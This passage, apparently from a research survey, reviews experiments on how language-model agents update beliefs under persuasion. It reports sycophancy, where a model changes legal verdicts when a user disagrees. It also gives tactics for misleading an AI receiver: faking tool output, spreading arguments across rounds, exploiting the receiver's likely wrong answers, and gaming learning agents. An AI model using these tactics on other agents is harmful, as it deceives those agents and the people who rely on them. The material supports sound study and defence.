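P = s × P₁ + (1 − s) × P₂

Each sentence of a text then multiplies the odds of P₁ against P₂ by its likelihood ratio.

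Wolf and colleagues proved that a long enough text can make any component with a positive share dominant, provided the component stays distinguishable from the rest, meaning that its own sentences keep raising its odds by some minimum amount on average, however much text has come before. Training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it therefore only lengthens the text required. If each sentence doubles the odds, a component that starts with a share of one in a million reaches one half after 20 sentences, and one that starts at one in a billion does so after 30.

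The theorem is consistent with the bound on false claims because the bound applies to text drawn at random. Text drawn at random from P₂ would reach a likelihood ratio of a million at most once in a million times, but a sender can choose text that is probable under P₁ and improbable under P₂. A model that updates as if this text came from one of its components has misjudged how the sender chooses messages. The text doesn't have to be true, because the update depends only on how typical it is of each component. The sender is still limited by the length of the text, because each sentence can shift the model's beliefs only so far.

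In practice, the evidence accumulates more slowly than in this example. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* gives a formula for a model's log odds on a concept after N examples that all point towards it:

log odds = b + γN^c + am

Here b is the initial log odds, γ is the strength of the first example, and c is below 1 because later examples add less. The last term covers activation steering, in which an operator adds a vector of size m to the network's internal state. On this account, examples act as evidence and steering changes the prior. Without steering, the concept becomes more likely than not after

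N* = (−b/γ)^(1/c)

examples. With γ = 1 and c = 0.5, a concept that starts at 1% crosses over after about 21 examples, and one that starts at 0.01% after about 85. A prior a hundred times lower thus costs the sender four times the length.

The researchers fitted the formula to Llama-3.1-8B, using personality profiles to which the model initially gave low probability. The predicted crossover points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones, and the approach also worked on two other models of similar size. The formula covers only two-way concepts, and it describes averages over many contexts better than individual responses. In the main experiments, every example pointed the same way, so the results don't show what happens when a rival sender answers.

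An operator can use steering to lower the starting point, which moves the crossover further away but doesn't remove it. If a Bayesian receiver knew that its sender would supply the same examples whatever the truth, those examples would not change its beliefs.

### How much of its first answer a model keeps

The mixture account assumes that a model multiplies its full prior odds by a likelihood ratio. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) tested this assumption in more than ten million trials with twelve models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families.

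One of their examples asks for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and reports that a calculator got 137. Before showing such a report, the researchers recorded how probable the model found each candidate answer. They then presented one candidate, either as a tool's output or as a user's sentence, and recorded the probabilities again. The results approximately fit a law for the proposed answer against any other:

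posterior odds = (prior odds)^w × e^φ

The exponent w is the prior weight, and φ, the tilt, measures how strongly the message favours the answer it proposes. The formula is Grether's rule with one measured quantity in place of the likelihood ratio and its exponent. A Bayesian has w = 1. On arithmetic, the nine models tested had prior weights from 0.20 to 0.65. Across 51 combinations of model and subject, including word problems, logic and physics, the weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.69.

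For example, suppose a model with w = 0.4 favours the right answer over a wrong one by 99 to 1. When a message proposes the wrong answer, those odds count as only 6.3 to 1, so the message needs to favour the wrong answer by a factor of 6.3, instead of 99, to make the two answers equally likely.

The measured tilts were far larger than that, ranging from 7 to 36, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of at least 1,100. A very large ratio can be reasonable, because a source can be wrong in many ways and so is unlikely to give a particular number unless that number is right. Suppose a calculator is correct 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 99 other values. It is 891 times as likely to report 137 if the answer is 137 as it is if the answer is 127.

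A sender can falsely claim to have such a calculator. All nine models tested on arithmetic adopted a wrong number more often when told "my calculator showed" that number than when told "I believe the answer is" that number, with a median gap of about 18 percentage points. A tool's output was even more persuasive and lowered the prior weight, which ranged from 0.00 to 0.44 for tools and from 0.30 to 0.85 for users. For Gemma-4-E4B, the smallest Gemma model tested, the prior odds had no measurable influence after a tool's report.

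Kawada and Kellis point out that a model that reads only text cannot tell which of two sources wrote a message if either could have written it. A sender who can imitate a tool's output therefore gets the same trust as the tool. The supplier's cheap talk becomes more persuasive when the supplier formats it as a measurement.

A receiver should give its prior little weight when its first guesses are often wrong. On most of the arithmetic items the researchers examined for this, the models gave their most common wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. On problems a model almost never solved alone, showing it a wrong number close to the truth raised its success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%. But when the model should have relied on its own answer, the same kind of message cut its success rate from 76% to 22%.

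Some false answers also persuade much better than others. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer in 65% of trials and comparable wrong answers in 6%. A sender with a copy of the receiver can find the receiver's most common wrong answer by asking the copy the question many times.

### Rejecting an answer and then using it

Being able to check a claim might protect the purchasing agent from being misled by it. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles in which a model has to set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. A solution can be hard to find, but checking one only requires going through the conditions.

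The researchers gave the models puzzle assignments that broke at least one of the puzzle's conditions. When they asked only whether an assignment was valid and let the models work through it, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the invalid assignments, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. In separate trials, they asked the models to solve the same puzzles and presented the same assignments as suggestions from a user or a tool. Each model then gave as its answer between 93% and 100% of the assignments it had rejected. Qwen3-32B had rejected every invalid assignment, and it answered with all of them.

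The same gap appeared in physics and molecular biology. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task where the checks were informative enough to analyse, models adopted more than 80% of rejected answers, and in one they adopted 99.4%. The gap was smaller for a DNA task in which the model could check the answer position by position.

In most of these trials, the models could have checked but didn't. Ten of the twelve wrote a median of at most 33 tokens of working in the science tasks, although the limit was 4,096. Gemma-4-31B wrote more, and it adopted 45% of the wrong answers in the shortest third of its responses but 21% in the longest third. When it had to answer briefly, it adopted 93%.

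These were open models with at most about 70 billion parameters, and the tasks were synthetic. The gap may differ in stronger models that always reason at length. Still, the result shows that an operator can't infer from a receiver's score on a fact-checking test how often false claims will change what the receiver does.

### A case spread over several messages

If the law applies each time a message arrives, the new message discounts both the prior and all earlier messages. After n messages, the prior has weight wⁿ. With w = 0.4, prior odds of 99 to 1 against a claim count as 6.3 to 1 after one message, 2.1 to 1 after two and 1.3 to 1 after three.

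Kawada and Kellis tested this with pairs of messages on the arithmetic problems. How much the second message moved a model depended on the model's beliefs after the first message and hardly at all on its original beliefs, as the law predicts. When the two messages agreed, the second moved the model less than the first had. This reduction was smaller than predicted in seven models and larger than predicted in the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. When the messages disagreed, the later one had more influence.

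This resembles the judge who underuses her prior in every round, whom a patient prosecutor can persuade without limit. Kawada and Kellis didn't study a sender that plans its messages. But if their law still holds in longer conversations, Kobayashi's theorem implies that such a sender would gain by spreading its case over several rounds.

That inference goes beyond the data. The tests used at most two distinct messages, and every message proposed an answer, so they don't show whether an empty message would also weaken the prior. The models largely discounted exact repeats, so the sender would have to vary its messages. An honest correction that arrived last would also benefit from the advantage of later messages.

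### Several reports from one source

An exact copy of a report is easy to discount. Reports that share a source are harder, because each often carries some new information and the receiver has to decide how much. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses 2,976 problems built so that the right amount is known exactly.

Each problem has a hidden yes-or-no state and two sources, each of which sends three reports. Every report is correct 65% of the time. The problems differ in how strongly the errors in one source's reports are correlated. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if the errors are fully correlated. The prompt discloses all these parameters, so Bayes's rule gives an exact posterior for every problem.

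The researchers asked four models for their posteriors, with and without an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. The table gives each model's root-mean-square distance from the exact posterior in percentage points, first without the instruction and then with it.

| Model | Independent reports | Fully dependent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Below 1 → 21 | Below 1 → below 1 |
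| GPT-6.1 Sol | Below 1 → 21 | Below 1 → below 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 → 21 | 18 → 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 → 25 | No clear change |

Without help, Opus and Sol came within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact posterior in all but three of 5,952 answers. They also followed the instruction perfectly, which made them discard useful evidence whenever the reports were not fully dependent.

Haiku gave three fully dependent reports a weight of 2.9 instead of 1, which is the mistake that the instruction to count each source once is meant to correct. The instruction helped it greatly in that case but made it worse when the reports were independent. Luna tended to give reports too little weight, and more than half of its unaided answers repeated the prior. It rarely followed the instruction, but its answers still moved slightly closer to the truth when the reports were independent.

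An operator therefore cannot use the instruction as a general defence against correlation neglect. A gentler note told the models that copies add nothing and that how much other reports add depends on how the source produced them. This note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped Haiku much less than the instruction did when the reports were fully dependent.

Part of the contrast between the models may come from their reasoning settings, since Opus and Sol used low-effort reasoning while Haiku and Luna had reasoning turned off. The problems also gave unusually full information about their sources. When Shao and colleagues withheld the exact parameters and described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the full-information posterior in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when given the parameters. Some loss was unavoidable without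 those figures.

A strategic sender would also hide that its ten witnesses all heard the same rumour. Even a receiver that combines labelled reports perfectly cannot correct for a shared source it doesn't know about.

### Beliefs that move without new evidence

Exact posteriors exist only for problems with known probabilities. For ordinary questions, researchers can test a weaker condition, the martingale property, which requires a Bayesian's expected future belief to equal its present belief.

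Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain their version with a clinical trial. Suppose a model has seen results for 50 of the 100 patients and predicts the outcome for another. If it first generates results for some of the missing patients and adds them to its context, its prediction should stay the same on average over many repetitions, because the generated results contain no information that the model didn't already have.

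Falck and colleagues tested whether models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learn from context in a Bayesian way, using three simple synthetic tasks. If a Bayesian learner generates data from its own predictions and then updates on that data, its predictions should not change on average. The models met this condition over short runs of data they had generated, but their predictions drifted over longer runs in some settings. The researchers concluded that the models' learning from context is not Bayesian.

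Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions, asking a model to answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. In their example from a commonsense benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers into the prompt at the start removed most of this drift. Fine-tuning the model with a penalty for drift also reduced it, without lowering accuracy.

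The early drift matters for persuasion because it moves the receiver's beliefs without the sender having to provide evidence. A sender that knows which way a receiver drifts when it answers repeatedly may only need to keep asking. Stable averages offer limited reassurance, since Kim and colleagues note that they are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove that it holds. Even the property doesn't show that a receiver learns from evidence, because a receiver that never changed its beliefs would also satisfy it.

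*Martingale Score* tests for a different failure by regressing a model's changes in belief on its initial beliefs. The slope should be zero for a Bayesian. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. A receiver that underuses its prior, like the models in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests, would tend to show a negative slope, as its beliefs move towards the middle. A model could show both patterns, becoming more entrenched as it reasons alone but deferring to a message that proposes an answer.

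### How much evidence a settled belief is worth

Two receivers that both assign an event a 50% probability can differ greatly in how easily a sender moves them. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of an unfamiliar coin and someone who has seen twenty in forty make the same prediction, but a few more tosses will shift the first person's belief much more. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure this firmness by giving a model some coin tosses, adding new ones and calculating how many new tosses carry as much weight as its old belief. For a Bayesian, a belief formed from 64 tosses carries as much weight as 64 new ones.

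In tests of nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, a belief formed from 64 coin tosses was worth 20 to 53 observations when the model had read the tosses one by one. When the model had read only the totals, which contain the same evidence about the coin, the belief was worth 9 to 151 observations. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

These differences are large enough to matter to a sender. Suppose a receiver believes a coin is fair, and a sender shows it sixteen new tosses, twelve of them heads. If the old belief carries as much weight as 64 observations, the estimate should rise from 50% to about 55%. If it carries the weight of 9, the estimate rises to 66%, and if it carries the weight of 151, to only 52%. The receiver's first answer would be 50% in all three cases, so the sender could not tell from it which case applied.

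The form of the new evidence also mattered. In most of the models tested with both forms, new tosses reported as a total moved the estimate about twice as far as the same tosses listed one by one. When the new tosses continued the original line of results, some models almost ignored them in predicting the next toss. A supplier that learned this about a purchasing agent could report its successes as totals and leave the unfavourable history as a long list.

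An operator might instead try to fix the agent's belief with an instruction. Li and colleagues told the models to assume a particular probability of heads. No model revised that probability in response to new tosses when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, but four did when asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads.

Setting the belief inside the network did not reliably make it more resistant to new evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, a steering vector added once produced the intended prediction, but sixteen new tosses removed at least 88% of its effect, compared with 58% of the effect of a real record. In Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model, the steered belief held up about as well as one based on a real record.

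Li and colleagues propose that the models re-estimate the amount of evidence behind a belief from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a count. Results from three of the models support this explanation. When they reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old totals, added the new ones and answered from the sum. The 64 tosses then counted as between 58 and 67 observations in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total.

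Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both totals and written-out records a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave totals 55% to 73% of the weight of a written-out record. Opus always reasons before it answers, so its result may come from the same written arithmetic.

### Training a model to update like a Bayesian

Operators could also try to remove the mistakes through training. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that earlier researchers had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a user with hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. It then sees which flight the user prefers and can use that information in the next round.

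The researchers trained Gemma-2 9B in two ways. One version learned to predict the flight the user actually preferred, and the other learned to copy an ideal Bayesian assistant, which makes the best recommendation the evidence so far allows and is therefore sometimes wrong. On new cases, the version trained to copy the assistant matched its recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on users' actual preferences. Without either kind of training, the model matched them little more often than the one in three expected by chance.

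Teaching with the Bayesian's fallible answers works better than teaching with the true ones, probably because the true answer in an early round depends on preferences the model has had no chance to learn, while the Bayesian's answer shows what the evidence so far supports. The model with the Bayesian teacher also made more sensible errors. When it failed to pick the ideal assistant's first choice, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last.

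Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for beliefs inside the network. From its middle layers, they could read off estimates of the user's preferences before and after the latest choice. Changing these beliefs changed the recommendations only to some extent, and no single layer or position accounted for the whole effect. An explicit Bayesian calculation from the same beliefs was about as accurate as the model's own recommendations, so the model was using its beliefs well and its remaining errors came mostly from the beliefs themselves. The version trained on true answers contained information about the user that its recommendations were not based on.

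Shuffling the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either trained version, as Bayes's rule requires. One random choice by the user also had no significant effect, although three made the recommendations worse. But the users in the training data always choose the flight that suits them best, so the model learned the likelihood ratios of sincere choices. A user who chose flights to steer its later recommendations would be exploiting those ratios.

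## How far conversations have moved language models

Besides reporting a result, a sender in a conversation can argue, cite authorities, answer objections and try again. Most experiments on persuading language models allow all of this and measure how far the receiver's beliefs have shifted by the end.

Cheng and You had models argue for 475 contested claims from debate websites and earlier persuasion studies. The receiver rated its support for each claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The table gives the average rise in that rating for some of the sender-receiver pairs they tested.

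| Sender | Receiver | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

After one round, Llama looks like the most resistant of the three receivers. After three rounds, Qwen does.

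The result also depends on the sender. DeepSeek-R1 gained more than five times as much over three rounds against the Llama receiver as the weakest sender in the table. Cheng and You also trained a small sender, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed. Its three-round gain against the Llama receiver rose from 0.21 to 0.38, and it also improved against the Qwen and Mistral receivers, which it had not trained on. A shift measured with one sender is therefore a lower bound on what the best possible sender could achieve.

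In three-round conversations, DeepSeek-R1 gained an average of more than one point against each of the three receivers. It couldn't have gained that much if they had been Bayesian, had accurate priors and understood their sender. Such a receiver's posteriors average to its prior, so its expected score for a claim can't rise on average. If it reports that score rounded to the nearest whole number, the sender can gain only from the rounding, for example by raising the expected score from 3.4 to 3.5 in most conversations, so that the receiver reports 4 instead of 3. Gains of this kind always average less than one point.

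This doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 misled them. Contested claims have no agreed answer, and a receiver that starts out too sceptical should become more favourable when it reads good arguments. Cheng and You also asked 45 people to review 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama, and the reviewers found the receiver's updates broadly reasonable in direction and size. Being judged reasonable is a much weaker standard than following Bayes's rule.

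### False answers to questions with known answers

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, used 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether social media posts were hateful. They kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. GPT-4o then wrote arguments for the wrong answer, and the receiver read these arguments over four turns. After each turn, the researchers asked the question again but did not add this check to the conversation.

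Robustness here is the share of questions on which the arguments did not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Averaged over the three subjects, it ranged from 72% for GPT-4o-mini to 3.5% for Llama 3.2-3B, which usually switched to a wrong answer at the first turn. Larger models were not always more robust. Qwen2.5-7B scored 49%, while the version with ten times as many parameters scored 33%. Robustness was lowest on medical questions, averaging 18% across the six models.

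Under the bound on false claims, a Bayesian that is 95% sure of each right answer, and knows how its sender chooses arguments, would abandon at most 5.3% of its right answers. The other models may have started out less sure than GPT-4o, but even a Bayesian that was only 80% sure would abandon at most 25%. GPT-4o-mini, the most robust model, abandoned 28%. Unlike the Bayesian, the models didn't know how their sender chose its arguments. If they had known that it always argued for the wrong answer, they could have kept every right answer.

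Asking the models to state their confidence along with each answer lowered average robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. When a model changed its answer, its stated confidence had usually been falling over the preceding turns, so a drop in confidence may be an early sign of a change.

Huang and colleagues also tried two defences. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to keep correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments raised its robustness from 60% to 95% in this part of the study, and fine-tuning on examples of failed resistance raised it to 98.6%. Fine-tuning also raised Mistral 7B from 36% to 79%. Llama 3.3-70B stayed at about 14% after fine-tuning but reached 39% with the instruction.

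The sender in these tests is always wrong, so a model that ignored everything it was told would score 100%. The fine-tuned models still answered most questions correctly before any persuasion, but that doesn't show whether they would still accept a sound correction.

A fairer test includes senders that are trying to help. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the party game Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the wolves hidden among them. They showed 1,224 messages in which one player cast suspicion on another to 40 configurations of open models. Each model played a villager and rated the players from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf), then reported how far the message shifted its rating.

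A direct accusation raised suspicion of its target by 0.98 points on average when the accuser was a villager and by 0.74 when the accuser was a wolf, so the models believed honest players slightly more. This difference disappeared when they already trusted the accuser, with shifts of 0.94 for villagers and 0.96 for wolves. When they already distrusted a wolf, models with at least 30 billion parameters resisted its accusation, while those with 4 billion or fewer still moved 0.30 points towards it. Unlike most receivers in persuasion experiments, all the models were told in the rules of the game that some players had a motive to lie.

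### Judges that hear two advocates

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 legal cases on which appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, or Ireland had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model configurations, some of which used the same models that wrote the arguments, then acted as judges, each reading the facts and one argument per side.

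Because these cases have no agreed right answer, Suttle and Lillis measured how much the verdict depended on which model wrote the arguments. Each advocate argued both sides equally often on average, so each would win half the time if the quality of advocacy didn't affect the judge. The more successful advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge, and up to 90% in the most unequal pairing.

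Further tests reversed the order of the two sides and gave judges a single argument against the verdict they had reached on their own. The argument appeared either in a fresh prompt or as a user's reply to that verdict.

| Judge | Better advocate wins | Verdict changes with order | Changes after argument in fresh prompt | Changes after argument as a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
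| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

A low measured shift can come from poor judgement as well as from resistance to persuasion. GPT-5-nano had the lowest shift in the table by the first measure, but it changed most of its verdicts when the order of the arguments changed, and most arguments presented alone persuaded it. These results suggest that it couldn't tell the stronger argument from the weaker one.

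Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same facts and argument in the last two columns, but it changed its verdict five times as often when the argument came from a user who disagreed with it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A Bayesian would treat the two cases differently only if the user's disagreement were itself evidence about the law.

### Shifts that the answer doesn't reveal

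In the ten-round conversations that Geng and colleagues studied, the stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet shifted mostly in the early rounds, while their choices of action kept changing as the conversation went on. The shifts in belief and action also differed in size. A test that stops after two rounds or measures only stated beliefs would miss part of the effect.

The receiver's own messages can be just as uninformative. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulations of small social networks, in which 18 to 42 agents posted and replied for ten rounds. All the agents in a simulation ran on the same model, which was GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro. One agent always argued for a policy, and in half of the simulations a second always argued against it. After each round, the researchers asked each of the remaining agents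 a seven-option question about the policy and converted the probabilities of its answers into a score from 0 to 1.

With one persuader, 69% to 83% of the agents in the four sparser networks moved at least 0.10 towards its position, but only 22% to 52% did in the densest network. With two persuaders, the average score ended much closer to the answer the model gave without any context. Each post an agent saw directly from a persuader was associated with a shift of only 0.0025 to 0.0069 towards that persuader. An agent saw about fifty such posts from each side, which adds up to between 0.16 and 0.32. Posts relayed by other agents usually had much weaker associations.

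Only 0.18% of the agents' messages explicitly reversed a position, and 12.4% softened one. An operator monitoring only the text would have missed most of the shift in their views.

Some of that movement may have had little to do with persuasion. The researchers assigned each agent's initial stance according to its place in the network, so an agent could also move by drifting away from its assigned role. The main simulations all included a persuader, so they don't directly measure this drift. When there was only one persuader, the number of its posts an agent saw also didn't reliably predict how far the agent moved.

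Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) measured how often models changed their stance on contested claims and kept the new one after eight unrelated questions. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 87% of trials with no persuasive tactic and in 66% to 81% with one. GPT-4.1-nano did so in 52% of trials without a tactic and in 63% to 69% with one. Without the no-tactic trials as a control, counting every change as persuasion would have greatly overstated the effect on both models.

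The main question was whether persuasion affects later, unrelated work. An agent running on GPT-4.1-nano read an argument against its view on a contested topic and was asked to commit to the new position. It then did a web research or coding task. Other agents had a neutral conversation of the same form, or none at all.

| Before the web research task | Time taken | Different websites visited |
|---|---|---|
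| Persuasive conversation | 96 seconds | 2.42 |
| Neutral conversation | 61 seconds | 2.08 |
| No conversation | 83 seconds | 2.47 |

Agents took 56% longer after persuasion than after a neutral conversation, but their time after persuasion was closer to their time with no conversation. There was also no sign in the coding task that persuasion pushed agents further from their usual behaviour than a neutral conversation did. They took 25 seconds after persuasion, 51 after a neutral conversation and 21 after none.

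Web activity rose by a similar amount whether or not the agent's beliefs had changed. Combinations of persona and tactic that changed beliefs more often didn't reliably produce larger effects on later work either. The experiment therefore shows that earlier conversation can affect unrelated tasks, but it doesn't link the effect to a change of belief.

A follow-up gives somewhat stronger evidence that an agent's stance can affect its behavior. The researchers skipped the conversation and told each agent, just before the task, that it believed or disbelieved a claim. Agents told they believed it made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for those told they disbelieved it.

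### Comparing models with a Bayesian

Measuring a receiver's mistakes requires a correct posterior for comparison. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, estimated one for criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. They divided the trial records into pieces of evidence, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how strongly each pointed to guilt or innocence. Six models then acted as the court, reading the evidence in three rounds and deciding after each round whether to convict.

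For trials in which the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the researchers combined the ratings by Bayes's rule into a benchmark. The larger models' stated posteriors correlated moderately with it, and the smaller models' correlated less. This comparison can't separate errors in updating from differences in judging the strength of the evidence. The court read only descriptions of the evidence, without the ratings, so a model could update perfectly and still differ from the benchmark because it gave a witness less weight than Gemini did.

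Varying the order of the evidence is a cleaner test, because a Bayesian that has read all of it should reach the same belief in any order. One group of courts read the evidence most favourable to the prosecution first, and another read it last. After the first round, GPT-5, which had been prompted to update by Bayes's rule, convicted in 87% of cases in the first group and 22% in the second. Some gap was reasonable at that point because the two groups had read different evidence, but order continued to matter as the rest of the evidence came in, which was a mistake. Cheng and colleagues found this mistake in models of every size, and the instruction to follow Bayes's rule didn't remove it.

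They interpret the pattern as a bias towards early evidence, with courts discounting later evidence that conflicted with it. In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests, by contrast, the later of two conflicting messages had more influence. A sender therefore can't assume the same order of messages works for every receiver and task.

Training can adapt a sender to such mistakes. Cheng and colleagues trained some small senders against simulated Bayesian courts and others against courts that followed a mixture of updating rules. The second group changed the court's beliefs 2.5% to 12% more on average than the first, even when the court was GPT-5-mini.

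### A direct test of the limits

*Information Bargaining* (2025) notes that a receiver needs both the prior and the sender's signalling scheme for a Bayesian best response. None of these experiments gives the receiver both, so a large shift may come from poor updating or from a wrong guess about the sender.

An experiment based on the purchasing agent would separate the two. A computer generates each component with a 20% chance of being sound. The prompt gives this figure and sets equal losses for buying a defective component and rejecting a sound one, which puts the threshold for buying at 50%. It also gives the rates at which sound and defective components pass the supplier's test, and a program applies those rates exactly. Before the message arrives, the experimenter asks the agent how likely the component is to be sound, to check that it has accepted the prior. Afterwards, the experimenter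 records the agent's new belief and whether it buys. Each encounter uses a fresh copy of the agent.

If every sound component passes, the experimenter can gradually raise the pass rate of defective components until the agent stops buying those that pass. A Bayesian agent stops buying when the rate exceeds 25%. An agent with a prior weight of 0.5 keeps buying up to 50%, so the best supplier could sell it half of all defective components and make a sale in 60% of encounters, compared with 40% for the Bayesian.

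This procedure can find the supplier's true maximum because there are few schemes to search. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) notes that two messages are enough for a Bayesian receiver with two actions. A scheme therefore consists of two pass rates, and a program can try a fine grid of both. For receivers that may not be Bayesian, the experimenter should also try several reports per component, including some copies, to detect double counting.

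Further conditions could then relax one assumption at a time. The table gives the largest share of defective components a Bayesian would buy in each condition.

| What the agent receives | Limit for a Bayesian |
|---|---|
| One test result from a stated scheme | 25% |
| Repeated results, with the supplier choosing when to stop | 25% |
| One test result and a sales pitch by a writer who knows only that result | 25% |
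| A sales pitch alone, from a writer known to want every sale | 0% |

In the third condition, the pitch contains no information beyond the test result, so any extra sales must come from its wording. The experimenter could train the writer against the agent, as Cheng and You trained their senders. The measured effect would still be a lower bound, since nobody can try every possible pitch. Repeating the same conversations with neutral text of equal length in place of the pitch would show how much the agent drifts without persuasion.

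If the agent really buys 30% of defective components, a test on a modest sample of about 480 of them has an 80% chance of detecting that the rate is above 25%, at the 5% significance level. The experimenter should also report the share of sound components the agent buys, since an agent that never buys would satisfy every limit in the table.

Fréchette and colleagues' experiment with students already had most of these parts, including a known prior, an announced rule and a controlled probability that the sender could secretly change it. Researchers could repeat it with language models as receivers. They would also need a version that describes the supplier's methods in words, since even the best of Shao and colleagues' models did worse without exact figures.

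## Receivers that learn from repeated encounters

A purchasing agent rarely gets its supplier's exact error rates. If the two deal with each other often, the agent can record how its decisions turned out after each message and learn which response works best. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies such a receiver. In every round, the sender chooses any signalling scheme without committing to it, and the receiver responds based only on past rounds, without needing to know the scheme or the prior.

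### Regret and swap regret

A learner's regret is the extra payoff it would have earned by always giving the best fixed response to each message. If d is a rule that assigns one action to each message, regret is the largest value, over all such rules, of

sum over rounds of [payoff from d(message) − payoff from the action taken]

Swap regret also lets the rule depend on the learner's own action, so d(message) becomes d(message, action taken). It measures how much the learner would have gained by using the best replacement for each combination of message and action. A learner is no-regret if its regret per round approaches zero over time, whatever the sender does, and no-swap-regret if the same is true of its swap regret.

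An example adapted from Lin and Chen shows the difference. Each week, an agent that runs an outdoor site can buy storm insurance, go without it or close the site. Each week is equally likely to be stormy or calm, and the insurer knows in advance which it will be.

| Agent's choice | Agent's payoff, storm / calm | Insurer's payoff, storm / calm |
|---|---|---|
| Buy cover | 0 / 0 | −2 / 2 |
| Go without cover | −1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
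| Close the site | 0.1 / −1 | 0 / 0 |

(Lin and Chen's table gives the sender −2 where the insurer here gets 0 from an uninsured storm, but their calculation uses 0.)

A rational agent buys insurance only if it thinks a storm is at least as likely as calm weather. An insurer that commits to a scheme can therefore at best break even.

Now suppose that after each message, the agent chooses whichever action would have earned the most in total over the past weeks with that message. In the first 200 weeks, half of them stormy, the insurer sends "red" before stormy weeks and "green" before calm ones. The agent learns to close after "red" and to go without cover after "green". For the next 200 weeks, the insurer reverses the two messages. The table shows what each action would have earned in total after "red".

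| Action after "red" | After 100 storms | After 10 more weeks, all calm | After 100 more weeks, all calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy cover | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go without cover | −100 | −90 | 0 |
| Close the site | 10 | 0 | −90 |

The agent keeps closing for about ten calm weeks and then buys cover in the other 90. The insurer earns 180 from this, or 0.45 per week over the whole period. After "green", going without cover remains the leading option until the end, so the insurer neither gains nor loses in those weeks.

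The agent earns zero overall, and no fixed response to either message would have earned more, so its regret is zero. Its swap regret is 90, because it would have gained 1 in each insured week by going without cover.

Lin and Chen prove that a sender can exploit any "mean-based" learner in this way. Such a learner rarely takes an action whose total past payoff is clearly below that of the best action. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including exponential weights, which makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its total past payoff.

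*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains a remedy by Blum and Mansour. The learner runs a separate no-regret algorithm for each action and judges it by the rounds in which the learner took that action. After "red", the algorithm for buying cover would be judged only on calm weeks. The old storms would no longer count against going without cover, so the algorithm would soon recommend it.

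### Why low swap regret limits the sender

Against a no-swap-regret learner, the sender's average payoff can exceed the classical commitment optimum by at most an amount proportional to the learner's swap regret per round. Lin and Chen prove this even for a sender that knows the learning algorithm and changes its scheme every round.

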